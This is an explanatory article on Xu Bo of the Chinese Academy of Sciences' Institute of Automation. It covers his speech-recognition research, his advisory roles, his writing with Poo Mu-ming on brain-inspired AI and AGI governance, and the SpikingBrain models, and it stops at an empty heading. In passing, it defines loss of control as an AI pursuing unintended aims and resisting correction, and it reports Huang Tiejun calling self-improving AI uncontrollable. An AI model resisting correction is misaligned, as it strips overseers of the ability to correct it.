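# Xu Bo on large models, brain-inspired AI and AI governance in China

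## Xu Bo's career and part in state AI planning

Xu Bo (徐波) is a Chinese speech-recognition researcher who became director of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Beijing. The academy is China's main state research organisation, and CASIA is one of its leading centres for AI. CASIA teams built SpikingBrain, a set of language models that borrow from the way nerve cells signal. CASIA also worked with partners to build Zidong Taichu, a series of models that handle text, images and sound. Xu has written and spoken about how researchers might reach human-level AI, what could go wrong on the way and how to govern it.

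A CASIA director has better access to senior politicians than most scientists in China. The institute runs a national key laboratory for multimodal AI systems, and politicians go there to learn about the technology. According to CASIA, leading members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, made a study visit in March 2025 with their chairman, Wang Huning. This access does not make a director's opinions government policy, so a speech by Xu is weak evidence of what the government intends.

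A few terms recur throughout Xu's writing on the subject. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Training adjusts its parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between units. A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters, trained on very large amounts of data. A large language model is trained mainly on text, while a multimodal model also takes in images, sound or other kinds of data.

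Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which is any system useful for many different jobs, even if it falls short of human level. A chatbot that drafts letters and writes code is general-purpose in this sense. When a Chinese scientist or official calls for the development of 通用人工智能, only the context shows which meaning they intend.

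Brain-inspired AI has a structure, learning rules or hardware modeled on the nervous system. Embodied AI perceives, acts and learns in a physical or simulated environment, for example when a robot arm improves its grip by trying to pick things up. CASIA works on both. Early in 2025 it held a strategy workshop on embodied AI and a first "Brain-AI" forum, run with its laboratory for brain atlases and brain-inspired intelligence.

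### Training and offices

Xu earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at Zhejiang University and then a master's and a doctorate at CASIA, according to *Bo Xu*, a biography on the website of the automation department at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). The biography lists Xu as president of CASIA (a title also translated as "director"), head of the USTC department and vice-president of the Chinese Information Processing Society of China, but gives no dates for the degrees or appointments. The earliest firm date in Xu's career is 1991, the year of the first paper listed in *Bo Xu*, an author page in the CSAuthors index of computer science publications. The index counts at least 495 papers from then to 2024. Heads of laboratories are commonly listed as authors on their students' papers, so the count is a better measure of the size of Xu's groups than of Xu's own contribution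 to the research.

Xu Bo is a common name, and a second Bo Xu also works at CASIA. The computer science bibliography dblp has a separate entry for the second, *Bo Xu 0011*, with a warning not to confuse the two. The director is the one with the USTC post. "Xu Bo, Institute of Automation" on a paper or committee list is therefore not enough to identify the director, which matters for some of the government lists below.

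The CSAuthors page lists Xu as affiliated with the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, but any leading post there is unconfirmed. The deanship of the School of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences is also unconfirmed, and the USTC biography does not mention it.

It is also unclear whether Xu still runs CASIA in late 2026. The USTC biography is undated, and neither of CASIA's home pages names a director. The Chinese page has news up to April 2025, while the undated English page lists no event after April 2022. The English page highlights NACA, a brain-inspired learning method from a team led by "Prof. XU Bo", but this does not show that he is still director. NACA imitates neuromodulation, in which brain chemicals alter how readily connections between neurons change. The CSAuthors page for the USTC Xu also lists recent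 papers on biologically inspired networks of this kind, so he is very probably the same Xu who has been CASIA's director.

### Speech recognition and translation

Xu's early research dealt with the difficulty that tonal languages pose for speech recognition. In Mandarin, the syllable *ma* can mean mother, hemp, horse or scold, depending on whether the speaker's pitch stays high, rises, dips or falls. Many recognisers of the 1990s used triphones, which are statistical models of one speech sound together with its neighbour on each side. This helps because people pronounce the same vowel slightly differently after an *m* and after a *t*. According to USTC, Xu proposed a tonal triphone model at the end of the 1990s, in which the units also differ by tone.

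Such a model needs a much larger inventory of units. A language with 40 basic sounds has 40 × 40 × 40, or 64,000, possible triphones. If 20 of those sounds each come in five tonal forms (Mandarin has four tones and a neutral one), there are 120 sounds and about 1.7 million possible triphones. No collection of recordings contains enough examples of each, so builders of these systems have to pool similar triphones.

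Xu paired the model with a search algorithm that combined acoustic, linguistic and tonal evidence. Such a search scores each candidate sentence on how well its sounds fit the recording, how plausible its word sequence is and how well its tones fit the pitch, then picks the one with the best total. The work won a first prize for best paper at an international conference on Chinese spoken language processing.

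Xu then represented China in C-STAR III, an international programme on speech translation. Classical speech translation systems use separate components to turn speech into text, translate the text, and read the translation aloud. Early errors carry through to the later steps, so if the recogniser mistakes "horse" for "mother", the translation will be wrong too. USTC credits Xu with having greatly advanced Chinese work in the field, but he heads the department that makes this claim, so it is not a neutral source. The practical results are easier to check. Since 2005 broadcasters' monitors have used the group's speech technology on radio and television, and others have used it to grade spoken language automatically.

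### Continuous integrate-and-fire

One later paper combines Xu's work on speech with brain-inspired AI. In *CIF: Continuous Integrate-and-Fire for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Linhao Dong and Bo Xu (2019) proposed a way to find where each word or character ends in a stream of sound.

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices called frames and must determine which frames belong to which character, with many more frames than characters. The popular method at the time was attention, in which the model computes how relevant each frame is to each character it outputs. Attention is accurate, but in its ordinary form it needs the complete recording before it can start, so it cannot produce live captions. It also does not mark a clean boundary between one character and the next.

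Dong and Xu based their alternative on a textbook model of the neuron, the integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron adds up its incoming signals until the total reaches a threshold, then emits a pulse and starts again. In CIF, an encoder network turns each frame into a vector, a list of numbers describing the sound at that moment. A small additional network gives each vector a weight between 0 and 1. The model adds up the weights from left to right, and when the total reaches 1, it marks a boundary and passes on a weighted sum of the vectors so far. A decoder network turns that sum into a word, a character or a piece of a word.

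Take three frames with vectors h₁, h₂ and h₃ and weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. After two frames the total is 0.9. The third frame would bring it to 1.2, so the model splits that frame's weight: 0.1 completes the first unit and the remaining 0.2 carries over to the next. The decoder receives

c₁ = 0.4h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.1h₃

and the boundary lies in the third frame. Now let two more frames arrive with weights 0.6 and 0.5. The running total goes from 0.2 to 0.8, and the fifth frame supplies the missing 0.2, which gives

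c₂ = 0.2h₃ + 0.6h₄ + 0.2h₅

with 0.3 left over. Splitting the boundary frame makes sense because speech has no gaps between characters, and one slice of sound often contains the end of one and the beginning of another.

The rule can produce the wrong number of units, so Dong and Xu added several corrections. During training the correct transcript is available, so they rescale the weights to add up to its length. In the example the weights total 2.3. If the transcript has two characters, the model multiplies every weight by 2/2.3, or about 0.87. A separate penalty, equal to the difference between 2.3 and 2, pushes the network towards weights that need no rescaling. In use there is no transcript, and some weight usually remains at the end of a recording. If the remainder exceeds 0.5, the model outputs one more unit. In the example it is 0.3, so the model drops it.

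An error in one weight shifts all the later boundaries, a weakness that attention does not share in the same form. If the network had given the second frame 0.6 instead of 0.5, the first unit would have ended there and included nothing from the third frame. In exchange, the method works in a single pass from left to right and gives each unit a time stamp. The single pass suits live recognition when the encoder can also process its input in pieces.

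Dong and Xu reported a word error rate of 2.86% on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. This rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On a standard set of Mandarin telephone conversations, the character error rate was about 23%, the best published result at the time. The gap has a lot to do with the material, since people reading aloud in a quiet room are much easier to transcribe than people chatting over a phone line. Both results are now of historical interest, but researchers at Alibaba built the mechanism into Paraformer, a Mandarin recogniser, in 2022.

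CIF is only modestly brain-inspired. It takes one rule from a simplified model of a neuron and uses it in an otherwise conventional network that computes with continuous values on ordinary chips. The rule is useful because it solves an alignment problem. The paper does not test whether a whole model built along the lines of the brain would work better.

### The 2017 plan and its advisers

Xu's part in national AI strategy begins with the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017), which called AI a strategic technology that would shape the future and a new focus of international competition. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarises the plan's aim as making China the world's leading AI power by 2030. The plan's priorities were learning from big data, processing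 several media together, cooperation between people and machines, collective intelligence and autonomous systems. Large language models were not a theme, as ChatGPT was still more than five years away. The plan also described brain-inspired intelligence as poised to take off. It thus gave official backing to two of Xu's later interests, multimodal and brain-inspired models. By 2025, China was also to have initial AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI systems.

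In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, which included Xu Bo, to advise on major steps under the plan. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists the members. Seventeen, including the chairman, Pan Yunhe, were members of China's two national academies of science and engineering. Five came from industry, two were professors, and three, including Xu, had the title of researcher.

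That list of names doesn't include employers, so it is again unclear which Xu Bo is meant. The evidence favours the director. CSET's source for the committee's creation is a news page on CASIA's website, where the institute would naturally announce the appointment of one of its own staff. A national committee of this rank is also more likely to include the head of an institute than a junior colleague of the same name.

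How much influence the seat gave Xu is unclear. Min Wanli, an industry member, told a Chinese business newspaper that the committee's job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, especially on the AI industry. But CSET found Chinese media reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, its founding meeting and a February 2019 work conference of the Promotion Office, through which 15 ministries and commissions coordinate the plan. The public record doesn't show what Xu advised at either event.

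The money went through a separate channel, a national "major project" on new-generation AI. *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, the 2020 guide for applicants from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks. Applicants for work on common key technologies or on applications had to bring at least two yuan of other funding for each yuan from the state; for sensing and chips the ratio was one to one. The ministry would normally support only one or two projects per task, and each project had to cover all the research listed under its task. Rules this strict give the people who draft a guide considerable influence over what Chinese laboratories work on. Xu's membership of an expert group for this project is unconfirmed.

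A 徐波 of CASIA helped draft the project application guides for another state programme, on intelligent robots. The name is fourth on the expert lists for 2017 (*“智能机器人”重点专项 2017年度项目申报指南编制专家名单*) and 2019 (*“智能机器人”重点专项 2019 年度项目申报指南编制专家名单*). Both lists describe this person only as a researcher at the institute, which could mean either the director or the other Bo Xu, so they don't establish that the director held the role.

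There is also no confirmation that Xu sat on the national governance committee for new-generation AI, which the science ministry created in 2019 and which published eight principles for responsible AI that June. Xu's CASIA colleague Zeng Yi has been a member since 2019, according to *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from Zeng's brain-inspired AI project, BrainCog. Zeng is a prominent voice on AI ethics in China and abroad, but Zeng's positions are not evidence of Xu's.

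The last of these bodies is the expert group of the China Brain Project, the state programme on neuroscience, brain disease and brain-inspired computing. Xu's membership is again unconfirmed, but in 2016, before substantial state funding began, Xu co-wrote an article with the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming setting out the project's aims.

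## What Xu has written and said about AGI, its dangers and its governance

Most of Xu's arguments about AGI are in two short articles written with the neuroscientist Poo Mu-ming, one from before large language models and one from after. Between the two, Xu came to think much more highly of conventional AI and began to warn of its dangers.

### The 2016 overview, ten years on

Poo, Xu and Tan Tieniu (2016), in *脑科学与类脑研究概述* (an overview of brain science and brain-inspired research), argued for the China Brain Project, which the government was about to start. They wanted research on the neural basis of cognition at its core, supported by work on brain-inspired computing and on the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease. China was to reach an advanced international level in all three within 15 years, by about 2031, and lead in some areas. They had a stake in the project because the academy's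 centre for brain science and intelligence technology expected to take on national projects of this kind. Poo directed the centre and, according to the author note, Xu was its deputy director.

They found three faults in the AI of the day:

- It adapted poorly, because people had to define each problem formally and supply knowledge or labelled examples.
- It was not general. Speech recognition, image processing and translation each needed a separate model, and one model could not use what another had learned.
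- It used too much energy. AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. (The authors gave no wattage for AlphaGo.)

The complaint about generality has held up least well. A single large model can now translate, write code and describe a photograph, mostly because of more data and computing power rather than maps of the brain.

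The neuroscientist Zhang Xu, a member of the academy, repeated the complaint about energy in a 2026 interview, *中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (brain-inspired intelligence may reach ordinary homes within five years). Zhang said that an AI system as large as the brain needs 8 megawatts, which is 400,000 times the brain's 20 watts. That ratio depends entirely on how the size of an AI system is compared with the size of a brain, which Zhang did not explain. Zhang also said that few engineers yet know how to work with brain-inspired computing. In July 2026, Zhao Guangli's *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* still described the CASIA team behind SpikingBrain as "non-mainstream".

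Brain science has moved at about the speed the authors expected, or faster. They thought it would take at least 10 to 15 years to identify every type of neuron in the mouse brain and map the connections between them, and 20 to 30 years or more to do the same for a monkey. A group of mostly American laboratories published an atlas of cell types for the whole mouse brain in December 2023, but mapping the connections is harder.

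Neuroscientists are also still finding out what a single neuron does. 科学网's *人脑为何比AI更灵活？* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu Ninglong's team at the centre that Poo and Xu Bo once led. The team trained mice to choose between responses to sounds, then changed the rule without warning. Microscope imaging showed that the far branches of a neuron in the auditory cortex represented the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell body represented the sound, and that the cell compared the two. Artificial networks mostly treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. The finding therefore supports the authors' view that such networks are a crude imitation of the brain, but it does not show that a closer imitation would make better AI.

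### The 2023 article on language models

*Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence* (Xu and Poo, 2023) is much more positive about conventional AI. Xu and Poo write that models such as GPT-4 generalise amazingly well, point to a feasible way of building AGI, and have to a large extent passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They add that nobody has found an upper bound on what these models can do.

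A language model connected to a robot could also perceive its surroundings and learn from the results of its actions, so Xu and Poo expect such "embodiment models" to be more general and more capable. They present this as an extension of language models rather than a rival to them.

Their main objection is energy use. They describe networks with about 10¹¹ parameters, trained on about 10¹² tokens (words or pieces of words), and point out that a company trains a model once but runs it for every user. They put the cost of training ChatGPT at about $1.7 million and the cost of processing 1,000 tokens at 0.177 cents. At these prices, training costs as much as about 960 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A service that gives 100 million such answers a day would spend more on them in ten days than on training.

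These figures are prices, though, so they cover chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. Xu and Poo treat cost and energy as nearly the same thing throughout.

Xu and Poo cite the brain as evidence that something better is possible. It has 86 billion neurons and trillions of synapses, the connections between neurons, and uses about 20 watts. In their account, evolution produced many kinds of cell and a general wiring plan, and experience in childhood then refined the connections. AI researchers can't repeat that history, but Xu and Poo think researchers can copy two of its results, the structure of the brain's network and its learning rules.

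Xu and Poo argue that the brain gets its efficiency from many types of neuron, connected selectively within and between specialised modules. Developers of language models have mostly added more neurons, layers and connections of the same kind. Xu and Poo suggest drawing designs from the new atlases of brain cell types and connections, but don't say which features to copy first. They also recommend spiking networks on neuromorphic chips, where only a few units are active at any moment.

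### Replacing backpropagation

The proposal on learning rules is the most technical part of the article. Nearly all large models learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and corrects it accordingly. Take a network with only two connections in a row, of strengths w₁ and w₂. The input x gives a middle value h = w₁x and an output y = w₂h. With x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the output is 1. Suppose the right answer is 3, and measure the error as E = ½(y − 3)². Then

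∂E/∂w₂ = (y − 3)h = −1

∂E/∂w₁ = (y − 3)w₂x = −4

Training moves each strength a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ rises to 2.1 and w₁ to 0.9, and the output goes from 1 to 1.89.

The formula for w₁ contains w₂, the strength of a connection further along the network. A computer can look up w₂, but it has to keep the intermediate values in memory and make a second pass through the network. A synapse has no obvious access to the strength of another synapse downstream.

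Brains seem to learn using information available at the synapse. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Other rules determine whether a change fades or lasts. Neuromodulators such as dopamine act on many synapses at once. Xu and Poo propose that rules of this kind could improve backpropagation or even replace it.

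The difficulty is assigning credit. In the example, a purely local rule for w₁ could use x and h, but not whether the output was too high or too low. A chemical signal could convey to both connections that the output was too low, but not that w₁ needs four times the correction w₂ needs. That missing information matters a great deal in a network with billions of connections.

Xu and Poo see combining local rules with gradient descent, the step-by-step correction shown above, as a compromise. They cite the NGRAD hypothesis that differences in neural activity could carry an approximate error signal. But they report no experiment in which such a rule trains a large language model as well as backpropagation does.

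Xu and Poo say that most of the energy goes into answering users, but backpropagation runs only during training. A more efficient learning rule would therefore not reduce the energy used for each answer unless it also produced a network that does less computation. The proposals on network structure and chips matter more for reducing that energy.

Poo had been making part of this case for years. At a Beijing seminar reported by CASIA (2017), Poo contrasted the brain, which rewires itself over decades, with AI, which has a static structure and needs huge amounts of data and energy. It's hard to know how much of the neuroscience in the joint article is Xu's.

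### Testing the energy argument

The most striking number in the article comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis: replacing Google search with ChatGPT would take more than 4 million Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so the chips alone would need

4,000,000 × 400 W = 1.6 GW

That is as much power as 80 million brains use at 20 watts each. It is a lot of electricity, but Google search serves far more than 80 million people.

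Google said in 2025 that it handles more than five trillion searches a year. At that volume, 1.6 gigawatts comes to about 2.8 watt-hours per search. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes that every chip runs at full power all year.

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines, and that this figure had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain how the figure was calculated. By these figures, a typical query used roughly a tenth of the energy implied by the 2023 estimate.

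The comparison with the brain then looks quite different. A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours in 43 seconds. Someone who needs five minutes to write the same answer has spent more energy on it than the machine, even without counting the rest of the body. The brain's low wattage is real, but a brain is also slow at many of the tasks people give to chatbots. (The figure for Gemini leaves out training, and a long reasoning task can use many times more than the median prompt.)

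Engineers got most of these savings by conventional means: better chips, lower numerical precision and small models trained to imitate large ones. They also built models that activate only part of their network for each token. This resembles the sparse brain activity that Xu and Poo admire, but it doesn't require spikes or a new learning rule.

The claim that energy would hold back commercial use has therefore not held up well. In 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results, a limited version of what Xu and Poo thought would be too expensive. Their worry about total energy consumption has held up better, since people can use so much more AI that the total rises even as each answer uses less energy. Their remark that nobody had found an upper bound has held up best, because conventional models have kept improving since 2023. That improvement supports the opening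 of the article and weakens the case that further progress requires a new kind of network.

### The warning about AGI

At the end of the article, Xu and Poo say they fear that the power to design and use language models will be concentrated in a few large corporations driven mainly by profit, and in individuals whose motives are uncertain. They think this could be as dangerous as the unregulated use of nuclear power or biotechnology. They call for global governance based on consensus among all governments and industries, and say that this step, though difficult, "must be taken for the survival of humanity".

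That is strong language from the head of a state institute, and a change from 2016, when Poo, Xu and Tan discussed AI as a matter of national strength. They said a contest between a country with intelligent technology in its industry and armed forces and a country without it would be like a fight between a giant and a dwarf. They did not discuss what AI might do to humanity as a whole.

The warning takes up one paragraph. Xu and Poo give no date for AGI beyond a reference to the coming decades. The danger they describe comes from the people who hold the technology. They don't discuss loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction, or alignment, the technical work meant to prevent this. They also don't include states among the people to worry about, although states have armies and CASIA itself belongs to the Chinese state.

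Xu and Poo also don't name an institution. The comparison with nuclear power could have led to a proposal, because nuclear inspectors have definite materials to measure, such as uranium and plutonium. Xu and Poo don't say what AI inspectors would measure, or what should happen if a government refuses to join the consensus.

The two halves of the article are also in some tension. If brain-inspired computing made powerful AI cheap to run, large corporations would lose part of their advantage, but more individuals with uncertain motives could run such AI. Zhang promotes this future, in which small hospitals, companies and households train their own models on local machines. Xu and Poo do not discuss the trade-off.

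Xi Jinping announced the Chinese government's own position, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the article came out on 3 November. Xu and Poo last consulted their web sources on 9 October, so they had probably written most of the article before the announcement. The initiative is more specific than the article on several points. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for testing according to level of risk and for discussion of an international body within the United Nations. It also objects to technological barriers that hold back other countries, which Xu and Poo do not mention. That complaint is aimed largely at American export controls.

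China later proposed a specific institution. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. A report from Fudan University describes China's aim as turning AI from something a few countries and companies hold into a tool that more countries can use. This is close to Xu and Poo's worry about concentration, but the official emphasis is on sharing AI between countries, while Xu and Poo wanted to guide how anyone uses it.

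### Speeches and later statements

Xu has also used public speeches to promote a product. On 16 June 2023 (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023), Xu launched the Zidong Taichu 2.0 model in Shanghai. According to MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, Xu said that people learn and interact through several senses, and that AI needs the same ability to reach a higher level of intelligence. One example was factories, which produce temperature, pressure and humidity readings that a text model does not handle. Xu spoke of exploring a path to the industrial use of general AI, which here most likely means general-purpose AI. MindSpore is the software framework behind the model, so its account is promotional. It includes nothing from Xu on safety or regulation.

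Xu says in both the speech and the article, which came five months apart, that AI should learn from more than text, but warns of the danger only in the article. It is unconfirmed what Xu has said since then about safety, ethics or regulation, at the Zhongguancun Forum, the World AI Conference or elsewhere, so it is unclear whether Xu would still write the same warning in 2026, or a more detailed one.

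### Xu among Chinese colleagues

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), includes Xu and Poo in a survey of leading Chinese scientists and finds a high degree of scepticism that language models can lead to general AI by themselves. Its summary of Xu and Poo is partly fair, since it notes that the two expect embodiment to help language models develop towards general AI. But it quotes their passage on backpropagation and leaves out their statements that language models are a feasible approach with no known upper bound. Xu and Poo's article uses the contrast with the brain to explain why language models are inefficient, but the report makes it look like a reason why the models might fall short of general AI. It would be more accurate to describe Xu as a critic of the inefficiency of language models.

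The label of sceptic fits Zhu Songchun much better. Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that making existing models larger cannot produce AGI, because they lack a cognitive architecture and causal reasoning. Zhu compares China's progress with these models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. In an interview by Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu urged China to explore models of human cognition and learning from small amounts of data instead of following the American route.

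In remarks published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu calls Tong Tong, a simulated child, the first AGI agent. Zhu says Tong Tong began in one room with some toys, moved to a simulated flat with a family and then went out into a simulated town. Zhu also says that most company people who talk about AGI use the word to raise money. But Zhu doesn't compare Tong Tong with a large language model on the same tasks, so the remarks don't show which route is better.

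Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has changed position on how to reach general AI. Hannas and colleagues report that Huang named three paths: models trained on big data, embodied models trained by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. Huang thought a combination would be needed. By 2026, in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang said the path had been found in next-token prediction. BAAI's Emu3 model applies this method to text, images and video, and a version of it controlled a robot arm about as well as specialised models did. Huang now thinks that AGI already exists to some extent, if the term does not require self-awareness, and that engineers need not understand intelligence before they build it.

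This goes further than Xu and Poo, who wanted neuroscience to guide the design. Yet Huang has not given up on biology. According to 环球网, a Chinese news site, Huang expects AI to need structures more powerful and efficient than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the long run. In June 2026 Huang also raised a danger that Xu and Poo leave out, telling 智东西 that self-improving AI is feasible but not controllable, while advising against exaggerating the risk (*70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, 2026).

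Zeng Yi is the CASIA colleague whose interests overlap most with the 2023 article. Hannas and colleagues quote Zeng as saying that people can build truly meaningful and beneficial AI only by mirroring the brain and its evolution. In February 2025 Zeng still considered AGI far off, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025). That November he helped release a joint statement by the research network AIR Net (2025) urging researchers to explore several routes to AI even if one works better in the short term.

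Zeng also treats safety as something to build and measure. At the Boao Forum in March 2025, Zeng said that making large models safer need not noticeably reduce their ability to solve problems (环球网, *博鳌关键词之“AI治理*, 2025). Zeng leads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The stated vision for BORN, an AI engine that runs on Zeng's BrainCog platform, is a living AGI that would be a moral member of a future society. Zeng sees copying the brain as part of making AI safe, whereas Xu and Poo recommend it to save energy and leave safety to governments and industry.

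## SpikingBrain: a test of brain-inspired design in large models

SpikingBrain is the most direct test of Xu and Poo's claim that copying the brain would make large models cheaper. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng et al., 2025) describes two language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Xu supervised the project with Guoqi Li, a CASIA researcher, while Yuqi Pan and Yuhong Chou designed the networks. The work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in March 2026.

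At the launch, Xu said the model "opens up a non-Transformer technical path" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025), which still identifies Xu as CASIA's director. How far that is true depends on which parts of the transformer the team replaced and what each replacement achieved.

### Attention with a smaller memory

For each token it reads, a transformer computes three vectors. The query encodes what to look for in the earlier text, the key is what other tokens' queries are matched against, and the value is the information to pass on. Attention compares the query of token t with the key of every token s up to that point, then takes a weighted average of the values:

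o_t = Σ exp(q_t k_sᵀ) v_s / Σ exp(q_t k_sᵀ), summed over s = 1 to t

Token 1,000 needs 1,000 comparisons and token 2,000 needs 2,000, so the total grows with the square of the text's length. In a text of 4 million tokens, roughly thirty novels, the average token needs about 2 million comparisons in every layer. The model also has to keep every token's keys and values in memory.

SpikingBrain uses two kinds of attention that need less computation. In sliding-window attention, a layer compares each token only with the previous 4,000 or so. This cuts the average number of comparisons per token from about 2 million to 4,000, but the layer can't use anything earlier.

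Linear attention keeps a summary of the whole text instead. It drops the exponential, which allows the model to multiply keys by values as they arrive and add the results to a running memory:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀv_t

o_t = q_t S_t

Suppose every vector is a single number. The first token has key 1 and value 2, and the second has key 3 and value 1. The memory S is then 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5, and a query of 2 gives 2 × 5 = 10. Comparing the query with each token separately gives the same answer, (2 × 1) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 1 = 10, but takes longer as the text grows. In the real model, S is a table of numbers whose size stays the same however long the text is.

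The drawback is that the parts can't be recovered from a sum. A memory of 5 could have come from many different texts, so linear attention is bad at retrieving an exact name or number from far back in the text. SpikingBrain also has a gate that fades the old contents of its memory to make room for new ones.

The 7-billion-parameter model alternates between layers of linear and sliding-window attention. The larger model uses linear attention in all 28 layers, alongside sliding-window attention in 24 of them and full attention in the other four.

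### Experts and pulses

The larger model also uses a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 16 alternative sub-networks, and a small router picks one for each token. Another sub-network processes every token, so the model uses only about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters per token.

The model uses pulses when it passes activations, the continuous values inside the network, to its weight matrices. A neuron with an adaptive threshold turns each activation into a whole number of pulses. The threshold is the average size of the activations divided by a constant, which Pan and colleagues set to 3. If the average size is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and an activation of 1.0 becomes 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 pulses. If all the activations double, the threshold also doubles, and the count is still 5. The adaptive threshold keeps neurons from staying inactive or firing all the time.

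A neuron can send the value 5 as five single pulses over five time steps, or as the binary pattern 101 over three. Either way, a connection of strength w must deliver 5w. With single pulses, the receiving circuit adds w five times. With the binary pattern, it adds 4w and w, and it gets 4w by shifting the binary digits of w two places left, which takes little computation. The circuit never has to multiply, and it can stay idle when no pulse arrives. Negative pulses represent negative activations.

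Like the neuron behind CIF, Xu's earlier speech method, SpikingBrain's neuron adds up input until it reaches a threshold. In the usual spiking neuron, the accumulated charge leaks over time. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because it makes large models harder to train.

An ordinary graphics chip (GPU), though, uses no pulses. It rounds the activation to 5 and multiplies by 5 in one step. The pulses would appear only on a neuromorphic chip, which computes when a pulse arrives and otherwise stays idle.

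### Converting Qwen on Chinese chips

The team built both models from Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba transformer already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They kept its weights, changed the attention mechanism, and trained on about 150 billion more tokens to adapt the model to this change. For the larger model, they also copied the original sub-networks they wanted to expand and let the copies become different during training.

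Pan and colleagues say the conversion took about 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch, which they put at 10 trillion tokens. That is a reasonable measure of how much data a conversion needs. Most of the learning had already happened when Qwen was trained, so Xinhua was wrong to present the figure as a sign that the new design learns from very little data.

The scores show that the SpikingBrain models inherited abilities from Qwen. MMLU tests knowledge across many school and university subjects, CMMLU and C-Eval do the same in Chinese, HellaSwag tests common sense, and ARC-C tests hard science questions. Qwen has two sets of scores because the team tested it once in the software used for each SpikingBrain model.

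| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.8 | 73.6 | 74.2 / 75.3 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| CMMLU | 71.6 | 78.8 | 81.7 / 81.5 | 52.4 | 44.6 |
| C-Eval | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.6 / 81.7 | 51.5 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag | 70.9 | 73.3 | 72.8 / 73.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 |
| ARC-C | 43.3 | 42.0 | 44.0 / 43.6 | 52.0 | 45.1 |

The smaller model keeps roughly 90% of Qwen's performance and performs about as well as Llama in English. Its big lead over Llama and Mistral in Chinese comes from Qwen, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models were trained on little Chinese text.

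The larger model has more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B and uses more of them on each token, yet it scored slightly lower on all five tests when both ran in the same software. Any advantage over Qwen would have to be speed on long texts.

All of these scores were measured without pulse coding. When the team switched it on and stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers, the average score on a somewhat different set of tests fell from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger. So the coding lowers performance only slightly, but it isn't the source of the models' ability.

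The headline of Dou (2025), *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, is also misleading, since the team compared SpikingBrain with open models, most of them small, and not with ChatGPT. Dou is more useful on the hardware, reporting that the team used hundreds of GPUs from the Shanghai company MetaX. American export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's best chips, so Chinese laboratories badly want alternatives.

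Training on the MetaX chips ran for more than two weeks without interruption and used 23.4% of their theoretical capacity, against 25.8% on a cluster of Nvidia A800s. In a separate test, the smaller model processed text on MetaX chips at 77% to 93% of its speed on an Nvidia A100, and the gap narrowed as texts got longer. The engineers had to use old versions of some software and hold back some optimisations. The good performance on MetaX chips is probably the paper's most solid practical result, and it would have been just as useful if the model had no connection with the brain.

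### Where the speed comes from

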